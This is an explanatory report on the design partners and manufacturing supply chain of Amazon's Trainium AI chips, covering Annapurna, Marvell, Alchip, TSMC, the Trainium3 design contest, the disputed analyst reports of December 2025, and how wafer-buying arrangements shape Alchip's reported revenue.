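# Design partners and manufacturing supply chain of Amazon's Trainium chips

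## The steps in making a Trainium chip

Trainium is a family of AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for training and running machine-learning models. Amazon designs them for its own data centres and rents them to customers through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, as an alternative to Nvidia's more widely used chips. The AI company Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium.

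Amazon doesn't own a chip factory. It decides what a Trainium chip should do and relies on other companies to help lay out the circuits, print them on silicon, supply the memory and join the parts. Several of these companies also work for Amazon's rivals, so the number of chips Amazon gets depends partly on what other customers order. These shared suppliers also matter for compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power. Its advocates look for chokepoints, which are steps controlled by so few companies that those companies or their governments can restrict them.

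Annapurna Labs, a group inside Amazon, sets Trainium's architecture. Three veterans of Intel and Broadcom founded it in 2011, and Amazon bought it in 2015 for $350 million, as Goldman recounts in *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab* (2025). Its early chips for Amazon handled storage and network traffic. Its first AI chip, Inferentia, appeared in November 2018, according to The Next Platform's *How AWS Can Undercut Nvidia With Homegrown AI Compute Engines*.

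In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS and into an organisation under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) trace Amazon's newest plan, to sell Trainium3 chips outright from 2027 as well as rent them, to that change. Some Trainium chips could then end up in buildings that Amazon does not run.

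### From architecture to layout

A chip starts as an architecture, the overall plan of its computing cores, memory and connections. Annapurna turns a forecast of the models that customers will want to run into a specification. Its lead architect, Ron Diamant, says in Amazon's *Take a look inside the lab where AWS makes custom chips* that the team designed the full system first, whereas the usual practice is to build a chip and then fit a system around it. Anthropic also contributes to the architecture. Its compute chief, Tom Brown, told Goldman that the two companies discuss high-level architectural decisions for future chips. Annapurna's co-founder Nafea Bshara puts the lead time for a new AI chip at 18 to 36 months, so the forecast has to be made far in advance.

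In front-end design, engineers turn the specification into code that describes the chip's logic. Annapurna also does this step, according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), a technical analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis and the main public account of how the work on Trainium3 is divided.

Chip designers routinely license finished circuit blocks for standard jobs, much as programmers use software libraries. Patel and colleagues report that Trainium3's PCIe SerDes come from Synopsys, a design-software company. PCIe is a common standard for links between chips, and a SerDes is the circuit at each end of a link that converts many slow parallel signals into one fast stream and back. Trainium3 uses 144 PCIe lanes to exchange data with neighbouring Trainium chips. Each lane carries 64 gigabits per second in each direction, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes per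 second each way. A flaw in the licensed SerDes would severely impair the chip's ability to work with others.

Back-end design, also called physical design, turns the code and the licensed blocks into a layout of transistors and wires that a factory can make. Engineers decide where each block sits, route the wires between them, and check that signals arrive on time and that the chip does not overheat. Alchip, a Taiwanese design-service company, did this work for Trainium3 and also designed the package. A design-service company does design work on another company's chip and often arranges its manufacture. The custom-chip business of Marvell, an American semiconductor company, was the design-service provider for Trainium2.

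Press reports appear to disagree about who designed Trainium2. Goldman writes that Annapurna did, while Patel and colleagues write that Marvell did. Both can be right, because "designed" can refer to either front-end or back-end work.

### From masks to racks

At tape-out, the design team sends the finished layout to the factory. The layout becomes a mask set, the patterned plates used to print one chip design onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. Mistakes found later are slow and costly to fix because a correction usually requires new masks and another pass through the factory. According to Patel and colleagues, Trainium3 had two tape-outs. Alchip owns one mask set, codenamed Anita, and Annapurna owns the other, Mariana, which was to be used for most of the chips.

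The factory belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC uses the masks to turn blank wafers into wafers covered with identical chips. Each piece of silicon cut from a wafer is called a die. TSMC sells its manufacturing technology in generations called process nodes. Patel and colleagues say Trainium2 uses the N5 node and Trainium3 uses N3P, a refined version of TSMC's 3-nanometre technology. According to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, the move to 3 nanometres made the transistors denser and improved energy efficiency. How many of the dies work depends largely on defect density, the average number of chip-disabling flaws per unit of wafer area.

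Packaging joins the good dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies and arrives finished from specialist memory makers. TSMC's packaging method, called CoWoS, places compute dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin wiring layer called an interposer. The interposer sits on the package substrate, the small circuit board at the bottom. Trainium3 uses CoWoS-R, the version with an organic interposer. The finished package holds two compute dies and four HBM stacks, and Amazon counts it as one Trainium3 chip.

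Chips are tested at several points. Manufacturers normally probe the dies while they are still on the wafer, because packaging a bad die wastes the good memory packaged with it, and they test again once the package is complete. Amazon also tests early chips at Annapurna's laboratory in Austin, Texas, which it shows to visitors. The engineers there call the first power-up of a new chip the "bring-up". According to AIChief's *Inside Amazon's Trainium lab*, it comes after about 18 months of development, and the team stays in the lab overnight for it. In one room, Goldman saw an engineer booting chips on test boards while another adjusted components under a microscope. In a second room, loud enough to need earplugs, staff stress-tested chips in seven-foot servers. Large-scale manufacture begins only after prototypes get through their first runs, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported after its own visit.

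In the last step, outside manufacturers assemble the packaged chips into servers to order, using boards and systems that Annapurna designs. Each tray holds two Trainium3 chips, and sixteen of these trays share a rack with two trays of ordinary processors. In the air-cooled version, which Patel and colleagues expected to make up most of the 2026 volume, two of these 32-chip racks work as one 64-chip unit. The largest configuration links 144 chips, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025).

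The racks that hold the chips involve more suppliers. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) named TE as the only source of the copper backplane that connects the trays in Trainium2 racks, Astera Labs for the cables between servers, and both Broadcom and Marvell for network switch chips. Marvell can therefore earn money from a Trainium rack even if it did not work on the Trainium chip.

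### Why Amazon hires a design-service company

Amazon has employed chip designers for more than a decade but still pays other companies to do the back-end work. This is probably partly because physical design needs many engineers in the months before tape-out and far fewer afterwards. Amazon has released a new Trainium every one to two years, whereas a design-service company can move the same engineers from one customer's chip to the next all year round.

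Another attraction of a design partner is its tested circuit blocks. A block that has already worked in silicon on a given process node is much safer than a new one, because fixing a faulty block can require a second mask set, which is expensive. There is little evidence that this matters much for Trainium. Patel and colleagues suspect that some interface circuits from the Marvell version of Trainium2 remain in Trainium3, but they call the amount insignificant. The Synopsys licence also suggests that such blocks can come from elsewhere.

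There is better evidence for packaging skill as a reason to hire a partner. The same analysts report that Marvell had trouble designing Trainium2's interposer and that Alchip had to step in to produce a workable one. If an established custom-chip business can have trouble with this work, a customer with less packaging experience has good reason to hire a partner for it. But hiring a partner does not guarantee speed. The analysts say Marvell lost the next generation because its work on Trainium2 was slow.

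A design-service company can also help a small customer gain access to TSMC, because it places orders for many clients and knows TSMC's design rules and staff. Amazon, however, is not a small customer. Under the Mariana arrangement, Annapurna buys the chip components itself, yet Patel and colleagues say that Alchip did about as much design work on Mariana as on Anita. This suggests that Amazon is paying Alchip for engineering and has little need of an introduction to TSMC.

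Amazon also has less reason to keep a big permanent back-end team because outside labour is cheap. It bargains hard, and the analysts think its design partners make much less profit on Trainium than Broadcom, the larger rival of Marvell and Alchip, makes on its custom-chip deals.

AI may change that calculation. At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS described a group of AI agents that ran hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel and cut months of circuit optimisation to under a week. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that the energy efficiency of one important training circuit rose by 30%. That result covers only one circuit, not a whole layout, but companies have hired design partners to do this kind of work.

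### Four generations

The table uses dates of general availability because an announcement can precede usable chips by a year or more. Amazon announced the first Trainium in December 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS makes Trainium EC2 instances generally available*, and opened it to all customers almost two years later (Amazon, 2022). Trainium2's date comes from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances are generally available* (2024). Trainium4 has only a forecast. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, expects the first servers in production in the second half of 2027, as Haranas reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (2026).

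Memory capacities for the first two chips come from AWS's technical manuals, *Trainium Architecture* and *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, which use gibibytes (GiB). A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.

| Chip | General availability | Process node | Package | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium1 | Amazon: 10 October 2022 | Probably 7 nm (inference, see below) | Not established | AWS: 32 GiB, type not given |
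| Trainium2 | AWS: 3 December 2024 | Patel and colleagues: TSMC N5 | Patel and colleagues: CoWoS-R | AWS: 96 GiB of HBM in four stacks; HBM3 or HBM3E (see below) |
| Trainium3 | AWS: 2 December 2025 | AWS: 3 nm; Patel and colleagues: TSMC N3P | Patel and colleagues: CoWoS-R | AWS: 144 GB of HBM3E |
| Trainium4 | Garman, in Haranas: second half of 2027 (forecast) | Not established | Not established | Garman, in Haranas: twice Trainium3's capacity, so about 288 GB; Patel and colleagues: eight stacks of HBM4 |

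Every entry in the package column comes from analysts. The node for Trainium1 is a guess. NAND Research contrasts Trainium3 with earlier 5 nm and 7 nm nodes, so if Trainium2 used 5 nm, Trainium1 would have used 7 nm.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* says Trainium2 uses HBM3 memory, while Patel and colleagues say it uses HBM3E, the faster successor. Their 2024 analysis offers a possible explanation, which is that Amazon used both kinds and set them all to the slower speed in firmware.

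AWS's numbering can also mislead, because it counts from Inferentia and so calls Trainium3 its fourth-generation AI chip. Since December 2026 the family has also had an offshoot, Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a new chip that keeps its working memory on the die. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026).

### Where the evidence comes from

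Amazon's statements are the best source for launch dates and specifications, but a poor source for information about suppliers. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists the size of the on-chip buffers and the speed of every link, but doesn't mention a foundry, package type or design partner. Amazon's promotional page on its chip business gives an annual revenue run rate above $25 billion and also omits who makes the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* reflects this gap by stating that TSMC "allegedly" makes the compute dies.

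Press tours fill some of the gaps in the public record, but Amazon sets the terms. *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab* (PoweredbyAI, 2026) describes a March 2026 visit by a reporter who disclosed that Amazon had issued the invitation and paid for most of the trip. Accounts of these tours can also contain errors, whether from the visitors or from people who rewrite their stories. AIChief's version of the same tour describes Marvell as producing some of Amazon's chips, but Marvell has no factories and would have to send any such chip to a foundry.

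Suppliers' filings and earnings calls are the most reliable evidence about money because false statements in them carry legal penalties. But they seldom name the customer, and executives on the calls want to emphasize growth to investors. Any figure for Marvell's sales to Amazon may combine custom chips with network switches.

Most of what outsiders know about the division of labour comes from analysts' models. SemiAnalysis makes claims specific enough for a supplier to deny, down to the codenames of mask sets. But it seldom names its sources, and its articles repeatedly advertise the paid data model behind them, so it gains from sounding exclusive and certain. It also had to correct a 2024 article that said Trainium's software lacked an important communication routine, adding a note that AWS put the feature's arrival a year earlier. Analysts at banks and brokers have a different problem,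 since their clients may own shares in the companies they cover.

Taiwanese trade papers such as DigiTimes are closest to the factories and often report an order or a delay first. Their sources are usually unnamed people at suppliers, who may want to promote their own company or discredit a competitor. Brokers and foreign outlets then repeat the story, but their reports add no evidence if they all trace back to the same leak.

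## Who designed each generation: Annapurna, Marvell and Alchip

Annapurna has probably done the front-end design of every Trainium chip, but Amazon has changed the outside company that turns its code into a layout. According to Patel and colleagues, Marvell did this for Trainium2 and Alchip took over for Trainium3. A customer that can replace its design partner between generations depends on that partner much less than on a foundry it can't replace.

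The table follows their account. Entries marked "inferred" assume that Annapurna played the same role on the other chips as on Trainium3.

| Chip | Front-end design | Back-end design | Package design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium1 | Annapurna (inferred) | Not established, possibly Alchip | Not established |
| Trainium2 | Annapurna (inferred) | Marvell | Marvell, with help from Alchip |
| Trainium3 | Annapurna | Alchip | Alchip |
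| Trainium4 | Annapurna (inferred) | Alchip in the lead, with other design houses | Not established |

### Alchip and the first chips

Outsiders know little about who laid out the first Inferentia and Trainium chips. Alchip is a plausible candidate, though the evidence is indirect. *亞馬遜AWS擬外售AI晶片！世芯漲停超車聯發科 12檔概念股一次看* (黃, 2026) describes Amazon as an important Alchip customer that already works with it on in-house AI chips. Amazon also once bought Alchip shares through a private placement, a sale of new shares to selected investors. The stake suggests a fairly close relationship, but it doesn't show which chips Alchip worked on or whether it handled the layout, the package or both.

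Evidence about who designed Trainium1 would also largely show who designed Inferentia2, Amazon's chip for running trained models. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the two chips are nearly the same, except that Trainium1 has four ports for links to neighbouring chips and Inferentia2 has two. One layout effort could therefore have served both. This reasoning doesn't extend to the original Inferentia, an older design that Amazon announced in 2018.

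The record is probably thin partly because these chips attracted little attention. They were poor at training large generative models because the links between chips were weak and the software had many bugs. Amazon used them for simpler jobs such as training models to detect credit-card fraud.

If Alchip did lay out the first generation, Amazon switched to Marvell for Trainium2 and then returned to Alchip for Trainium3. That earlier work would help explain why Alchip was available when Marvell ran into trouble.

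### Marvell's work on Trainium2

On the day Trainium2 was released in December 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that Marvell and other companies were involved in Amazon's production increase for the chip. A year later it wrote that Marvell had designed the chip, which most likely means that Marvell did the back-end design and the first attempt at the package.

Marvell probably also supplied some of the circuits. Benzinga's *Marvell Technology Stock Slides To Start The Week* (2025) summarises a note from the brokerage Benchmark, which says Amazon licensed the SerDes for its next two chips from Synopsys instead of relying on Marvell. This implies that Trainium2 used Marvell's SerDes. It also fits with what Patel and colleagues suspect, that Trainium3 still has a few Marvell interface blocks.

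A design-service company can sell its own SerDes circuits together with layout work. A customer that buys both has to replace those circuits when it changes design partner, which adds cost and risk. Once Amazon had licensed SerDes from Synopsys, it could give the same blocks to whichever company did the layout.

Anthropic also contributed to the design, although its influence would have been on the architecture. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) says that Anthropic was heavily involved in the design process and that Trainium2 was becoming almost a custom chip programme for the company. That may overstate Anthropic's effect on the Trainium2 silicon. If a new chip takes 18 to 36 months, as Annapurna's co-founder says, Amazon must have settled the main specification by about mid-2023. Anthropic could still influence the servers and software after that, and it had more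 time to shape Trainium3 and Trainium4.

Patel and colleagues report that the difficulties were the slow schedule and the interposer. TSMC manufactures the interposer, but someone working for the customer has to lay out its wiring. In Trainium2, that wiring runs through six copper layers in an organic material. It has to connect each compute die to its memory at very fine spacing and deliver steady power as the chip's demand changes. A wiring mistake can delay the product even when the compute dies work.

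Alchip helped finish the interposer, so the back end and package of this generation can't be credited entirely to one company. This account comes from a single research firm, which doesn't say how much of the final interposer was Alchip's work.

### The Trainium3 design contest

For the next generation, Trainium3, Amazon had Marvell and Alchip compete in what Patel and colleagues call a "bakeoff", an industry term for comparing rival suppliers' versions of the same product. Both versions had to meet Amazon's requirements, but they divided the chip differently.

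Alchip's version kept the input-output circuits on the same die as the computing cores, as Trainium2 had. These circuits, which include the SerDes, carry data between the chip and the rest of the server. Engineers call such a combined die monolithic, even though each Trainium package contains two. Marvell instead proposed moving the input-output circuits onto a separate chiplet, a small die that does one part of a larger chip's job.

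Putting the SerDes on a separate chiplet can save money, because the chiplet could use an older, cheaper process node. SerDes contain a lot of analogue circuitry, which shrinks much less than logic does on a newer node, so they gain little from the expensive 3-nanometre silicon they take up on a monolithic die.

Removing the input-output circuits also makes the compute die smaller and therefore less likely to contain a defect. In the simplest statistical model, the share of good dies is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the defect density. For illustration, if the density were 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 50% of dies measuring 7 square centimetres would work, compared with about 55% of dies measuring 6 square centimetres. Trainium3 could have benefited from a smaller die, because Patel and colleagues report that defect density on TSMC's N3P node was improving more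 slowly than expected.

Chiplets also make it easier to change how a processor connects to other chips. Amazon planned to use several kinds of network switch during Trainium3's life, first for PCIe and later for a newer standard called UALink. If the input-output circuits are on a separate chiplet, a designer can in principle replace the link circuits without changing the compute die.

A disadvantage of the chiplet approach is that data has to cross a die-to-die link to reach the SerDes, instead of traveling only over ordinary on-chip wires as it would on a monolithic die. The link needs its own circuits on both sides, uses power and adds a short delay. The design team also has to tape out and test another die and fit more connections into the package.

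Marvell had good technology for that boundary. The blogger Irrational Analysis, in *Hot Chips 2025*, praised test results for a Marvell die-to-die link and ranked it well above competing links from Synopsys, Cadence and Alphawave. But good results for one circuit don't guarantee a finished accelerator. Marvell's recent trouble had been with packaging, and its Trainium3 proposal would have made the package more complicated.

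Alchip's version carried less risk on this point. Patel and colleagues say that Trainium3's package layout is identical to Trainium2's, with two separate assemblies that each hold a compute die and its memory. The assemblies communicate through the substrate underneath. Alchip could therefore start from a layout it had already helped get working.

Marvell lost, and Patel and colleagues attribute this to its poor performance on Trainium2. They don't cite any technical flaw in the chiplet design, so the loss is weak evidence about whether Amazon prefers monolithic dies and better evidence that it will drop a partner for being late. Marvell was dropped despite the advantage of knowing the previous chip in detail.

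### The dispute of December 2025

Other reports from the same period describe Marvell's role differently. After Amazon's earnings call of 30 October 2025, TrendForce reported in *AWS’s Trainium3 Reportedly Draws Interest from Large, Mid-Sized Clients, Ramping Early ’26* that Amazon was developing Trainium3 jointly with Alchip and Marvell. TrendForce is a Taiwanese market-research firm with good contacts among chip suppliers, so its claim deserves some weight.

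Yet the story that Marvell had lost Trainium3 to Alchip was circulating before December. In a post about a Marvell earnings call, the blog Irrational Analysis wrote that half of the hedge funds knew about the loss and the other half learned of it from Marvell's guidance. The blogger gives no evidence for what the funds knew.

On 8 December 2025, four days after SemiAnalysis published its account, Benchmark analyst Cody Acree cut his rating on Marvell from "buy" to "hold". He wrote that he had "a high degree of conviction" that Marvell had lost both Trainium3 and Trainium4 to Alchip (Kawa, *Marvell sinks after Benchmark cuts company*). Marvell's shares were down 9% that morning. They were already under pressure because The Information had reported a few days earlier that Microsoft, Marvell's second-largest custom-chip customer, was in talks to move its business to Broadcom.

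Benzinga's *Has Marvell Technology Lost Its Amazon Business To Taiwanese Rival?* (2025) reports that Acree, after two days of meetings with people in the industry, linked the loss to the Synopsys licence and to Alchip's work on design, foundry arrangements and the back end. He also thought the loss explained why Marvell expected sales of its XPUs, its name for custom AI processors, to grow by only 20% in 2026.

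The main points of the Benchmark note match what SemiAnalysis had published days before. Acree may have learned them separately in his meetings, or the people he met may have been discussing the article. The two reports are therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, disputed the story on CNBC. According to Barchart's *Marvell's CEO Says the Company Didn't Lose Any Orders*, he said that "we didn't lose any business" and that nothing had changed between Tuesday and Friday. Marvell had reported its results on Tuesday 2 December, and the Microsoft story appeared that Friday.

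Murphy had been less direct on the earnings call. JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur asked him about Marvell's part in Amazon's future chips. Murphy answered that Marvell's forecast already included the move from its lead XPU customer's current product to the next one, and that Marvell had the orders. He didn't name Trainium3. Acree found the answer inconclusive and suspected that the forecast rested on continuing sales of Trainium2 and on work for Kuiper, Amazon's satellite-internet project.

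Sur took Marvell's side. In a note published before Benchmark's, he said Marvell was already working on both Trainium3 and Trainium4. He also argued that its planned purchase of Celestial AI, a start-up that connects chips with light, would give it technology Amazon would need. His view rested partly on Marvell's own account. According to a report reposted by iTiger, a brokerage site, Marvell's managers had said in a private briefing that orders for Trainium3 covered all of 2026 and that early design work with AWS on a 2-nanometre successor had begun.

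The brokerage Stifel also defended Marvell, calling the reports misleading. It argued that Marvell would probably have had to tell regulators about any major cancellation. But the lack of a disclosure proves little, because a company can lose a contest for a future chip without anyone cancelling an order. Stifel also conceded that Marvell might supply less of Amazon's next chip than it had of Trainium2, which puts its position closer to Benchmark's than its tone suggests.

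### What can be reconciled

Separating the stages of a chip's development resolves some of the conflict. Marvell and Alchip both prepared versions of Trainium3, so TrendForce's description of the development as "joint" could refer to the period when the two companies were competing. The description would be wrong only if it meant that the chip Amazon now makes contains substantial work from both.

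Murphy's denial could also be literally true if Amazon had chosen Alchip months earlier. Marvell's forecast would already have reflected the decision, and Marvell would not have lost any business in the first week of December. This reading fits the earlier post by Irrational Analysis, but it assumes that Murphy worded his denial very carefully on live television.

Companion chips could account for more of the gap. Counterpoint Research's *Marvell Pioneering Drive into New Era of Cloud Optimized Silicon* distinguishes Marvell's XPUs from its "XPU attach" products, which are chips that support a customer's main processor, such as memory-expansion controllers and network cards with their own processors. Marvell could sell such parts for Trainium3 racks while Alchip designed the accelerator. Analysts would then disagree about whether Marvell had kept Amazon's business, depending on whether they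 counted everything it sold into those racks or only the main chip.

Some coverage from 2026, such as AIChief's account of the Austin laboratory, still names Marvell as a maker of Amazon's chips. That description fits Trainium2, which Marvell worked on and which remains in use in large numbers, but it is out of date for the Trainium family as a whole.

One part of Marvell's account doesn't fit any of these explanations well. Futurum's *Marvell Q3 FY 2026 Posts Record Revenue, Higher Data Center Outlook* reports that Marvell had secured purchase orders through the following year for its lead 3-nanometre XPU programme. Trainium2 can't be that programme, because TSMC makes it on the older N5 node. Companion chips are also a poor fit if Marvell was using "XPU" in its usual sense of a main processor.

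The lead programme was probably Amazon's rather than Microsoft's Maia chip, which also uses a 3-nanometre process. Amazon was Marvell's largest XPU customer and Microsoft its second-largest, and Futurum adds that Marvell expected a second major XPU customer to contribute mainly in its fiscal year 2028, which starts in early 2027. The iTiger report names Trainium3 as the chip with a full year of orders.

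These statements contradict Benchmark's claim that Marvell had lost Trainium3. Perhaps Marvell had a production role in some version of the chip that SemiAnalysis missed, or applied the XPU label more broadly than usual. JPMorgan's account of the briefing may also have been too favorable to Marvell.

Marvell's later results don't show which of these possibilities is correct. On an earnings call in 2026, Murphy credited the company's growth to existing custom programmes, including a flagship XPU, and to a new XPU programme for a top-tier customer, according to CEO Interviews. This suggests that Marvell either avoided the damage Benchmark feared or made up for it with other work. Because the customers aren't named, his comments provide little evidence about Trainium.

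The evidence favours Alchip as the company that laid out the main Trainium3 chip. SemiAnalysis describes specific arrangements, including the source of the SerDes and the ownership of two mask sets, while Marvell's side offers general assurances about orders. The financial press also treats Alchip as Amazon's partner. 黃 reported that Alchip's shares rose by the daily limit in Taipei when Amazon's plan to sell Trainium systems to outside buyers became news in December 2026. The headline of *誰與Google、聯發科爭鋒ASIC？* (2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, presented Amazon and Alchip as challengers to Google and its partner MediaTek. However, share prices and headlines follow what people already believe, so they are not independent evidence of who did the engineering.

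### Trainium4's two versions

The designer of Trainium4, Amazon's next chip, is harder to identify because Amazon may build the chip in two forms. Patel and colleagues reported in December 2025 that Trainium4 would have two development tracks, which differ in how chips in the same group exchange data. They had first described the split to their subscribers in May 2025.

One track uses UALink, an open standard that several of Nvidia's competitors and customers support. The other uses NVLink, Nvidia's own technology for linking accelerators. Each UALink lane runs at 224 gigabits per second. The NVLink version has a nominal rate of 448 gigabits per second, but it sends data both ways along the same wires at once, so each direction carries about as much as a UALink lane. This lets NVLink use roughly half as many wires, but its circuits have to separate the incoming signal from the outgoing one,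 and Patel and colleagues say this already pushes copper cables close to their practical limit.

The NVLink version of Trainium4 is better confirmed than the UALink version. According to NAND Research, Amazon said at its 2025 conference that Trainium4 would work with NVLink 6 and NVLink Fusion, the Nvidia programme that opens NVLink to other companies' processors. The chips would also fit Nvidia's standard rack design, so Amazon could use racks with the same dimensions, power supply and cooling for Trainium and Nvidia processors. The report of a UALink version comes from SemiAnalysis. It is plausible because SemiAnalysis also expects Amazon to use UALink switches earlier, with Trainium3.

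NVLink Fusion includes a chiplet that a customer can build into its own package. Amazon may therefore put Trainium4's input-output circuits on a separate die, an arrangement similar to one it decided against for Trainium3, but this time Nvidia would supply the die's design. Patel and colleagues warn that the extra integration and testing could delay this version, particularly because most of Nvidia's specialists in such circuits would be busy with Nvidia's next product. In return, Amazon could link 144 or more chips across several racks, compared with 72 in the Nvidia system they use as a reference.

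Alchip leads the back end on both tracks, according to the same account, but several design houses take part. Marvell could be one of them. Counterpoint Research notes that Marvell has joined NVLink Fusion and built a platform for custom chips that use UALink, so it can sell building blocks for either version. Futurum reports that Marvell had several 2-nanometre designs under way in late 2025, with production due to start growing in fiscal 2028. 黃 expects Trainium4 to use TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and the dates would also fit. But many companies plan 2-nanometre chips for the same period, so the match in node and timing is weak evidence that Marvell is involved.

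If Marvell has a supporting role, JPMorgan could be right that Marvell is working on Trainium4, and SemiAnalysis could be right that Alchip leads. Benchmark's claim that Marvell has lost the design would then be true only of the main layout. This is a guess, because nobody has publicly identified the other design houses.

At re:Invent in December 2026, Amazon raised its targets for Trainium4. A year earlier it had promised at least six times Trainium3's 4-bit performance, three times its 8-bit performance and four times its memory bandwidth. It now aims for ten times the computing performance and five times the bandwidth, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (Schilling, 2026) also presents these as higher targets. The performance figures are hard to compare unless they refer to the same number format,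 but the bandwidth target has risen by a quarter.

Amazon's target date of the second half of 2027 might not apply to both versions. If the integration work delays the NVLink version, as SemiAnalysis expects, the UALink version could arrive first.

The 2026 reports are more cautious about Alchip than SemiAnalysis was in 2025. 黃 writes that foreign brokers expected Alchip to win the design-service order for Trainium4, so they did not yet consider it settled. Morgan Stanley's October 2026 report on Alchip, cited by 黃, still listed Trainium4's market size and the allocation of manufacturing capacity among the events that could move Alchip's shares.

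The timetable suggests that this uncertainty is mostly about commercial terms. For servers to enter production in the second half of 2027, the layout has to be well advanced by the end of 2026, because TSMC needs months to make and package the first chips and Annapurna needs time to test them. Some company must therefore already be doing the back-end work. Alchip could be doing it without yet knowing how much of the production order it will handle. Trainium3 is a precedent, because Annapurna buys the components for most of those chips itself.

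## Who buys the wafers and what the design partners earn

Alchip's revenue from each Trainium3 chip depends on who places the order with TSMC. According to Patel and colleagues, Annapurna buys the components for chips made with the Mariana mask set, while Alchip buys them for Anita chips and sells the result to Amazon.

### Two ways to buy a chip

People in the chip industry call the Anita arrangement "turnkey". The design-service company orders and pays for wafers, packaging and testing, then delivers finished chips at a price that covers those costs plus a margin. It also charges a fee for the design work, called non-recurring engineering (NRE) because the customer pays it once per design, not once per chip. Under the Mariana arrangement, Amazon still pays for the design and may pay a small fee per chip for help with production, but the factory bills Amazon directly.

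Buying directly from TSMC should be cheaper for Amazon because it avoids most of a turnkey supplier's margin, which the supplier earns on the whole price of the chip, including the silicon and packaging that TSMC made. This probably explains why Amazon uses Mariana for most of the volume.

In exchange, Amazon has to forecast its own needs and pay for wafers months before it has chips to rent out. It probably also takes on more of the risk of bad dies. Turnkey customers commonly pay only for working chips, so the supplier loses money if too many fail, whereas a company that buys wafers usually pays for the whole wafer. This risk matters for Trainium3 because N3P's defect density has improved slowly. Patel and colleagues say chip designers were either revising their layouts to get more good dies or waiting for TSMC to improve the process.

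The two arrangements also give Amazon different amounts of control. With Mariana, Amazon negotiates with TSMC for capacity and owns the masks, so it could keep ordering chips after a dispute with Alchip. It would still want Alchip's engineers for any correction to the layout. With Anita, Alchip is TSMC's customer, and Amazon depends on Alchip to secure the wafers.

Patel and colleagues don't explain why Amazon keeps Anita. Perhaps Alchip has its own allocation of wafers at TSMC, which would give Amazon a second way to get scarce capacity. Anita could also be a way of paying Alchip, which may have accepted a low design fee in return for a margin on some of the chips.

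It is also unclear who buys the high-bandwidth memory for Anita chips. A customer can buy memory and have it sent to the packaging line, which keeps its cost out of the design partner's accounts. Memory is a large part of the cost of an AI chip, so Alchip's revenue per Anita chip could be much lower if Amazon supplies the memory.

### A worked example

Suppose Amazon orders 100,000 chips. All prices here are invented. Components, including memory, packaging and testing, cost $3,000 per chip. The design fee is $40 million, and the partner spends $20 million on engineers to earn it. Under the turnkey arrangement, the partner adds 15%, or $450, to the cost of each chip. When Amazon buys the components, the partner gets a support fee of $150 per chip instead.

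| Invented figures for 100,000 chips | Partner buys (like Anita) | Amazon buys (like Mariana) |
|---|---|---|
| Design fee | $40 million | $40 million |
| Components charged through the partner | $300 million | None |
| Partner's mark-up or support fee | $45 million | $15 million |
| Partner's revenue | $385 million | $55 million |
| Partner's gross profit | $65 million | $35 million |
| Partner's gross margin | 17% | 64% |
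| Amazon's total spending | $385 million | $355 million |

For the same number of chips, the partner's revenue is seven times higher when it buys the components, but its gross profit is less than twice as high. This gap comes from accounting rules, under which a company that controls goods before passing them to a customer generally records the full selling price as revenue, while a company that only provides a service records its fee.

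An outsider who sees only the revenue can therefore badly misjudge the volume. In the example, revenue of $385 million could mean 100,000 turnkey chips or 2.3 million chips that Amazon bought for itself.

The partner's revenue can also grow without any increase in the number of chips. If the partner buys the components for 10% of the 100,000 chips, its revenue is $88 million. At 40%, its revenue more than doubles to $187 million, though Amazon still buys the components for most of the chips directly. If the share stayed at 10%, the number of chips would have to almost triple for the partner's revenue to double, because the design fee doesn't grow with volume.

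### What Alchip's accounts show

Alchip's actual results before Trainium3 reached volume production show the same effect. The table's figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 come from Alchip. The later figures come from two summaries, Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) and BriefGlance's *Alchip Technologies Posts Mixed Q1 2026 Results*. Gross profit is revenue multiplied by gross margin.

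| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $297.4 million | 21% | $62 million |
| Q3 2025 | $223 million | 28% | $62 million |
| Q4 2025 | $152.7 million | 42% | $64 million |
| Q1 2026 | $132.4 million | Over 50% | Over $66 million |

Alchip's revenue fell by more than half in nine months, but its gross profit rose slightly. The company was shipping fewer chips and earning a larger share of its sales from design work. Its chairman and chief executive, Johnny Shen, said that non-recurring engineering (NRE) made up 30% to 40% of sales in the third quarter of 2025 and that this had raised the margin.

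Alchip reported revenue of $992 million for 2025, down from $1.6 billion the year before. Operating income fell much less, from $202 million to $161 million. Shen called the year a "hiccup". Quartr attributes it to Alchip missing a product generation at its top customer, and says Alchip later regained the relationship, with new production due in the second quarter of 2026.

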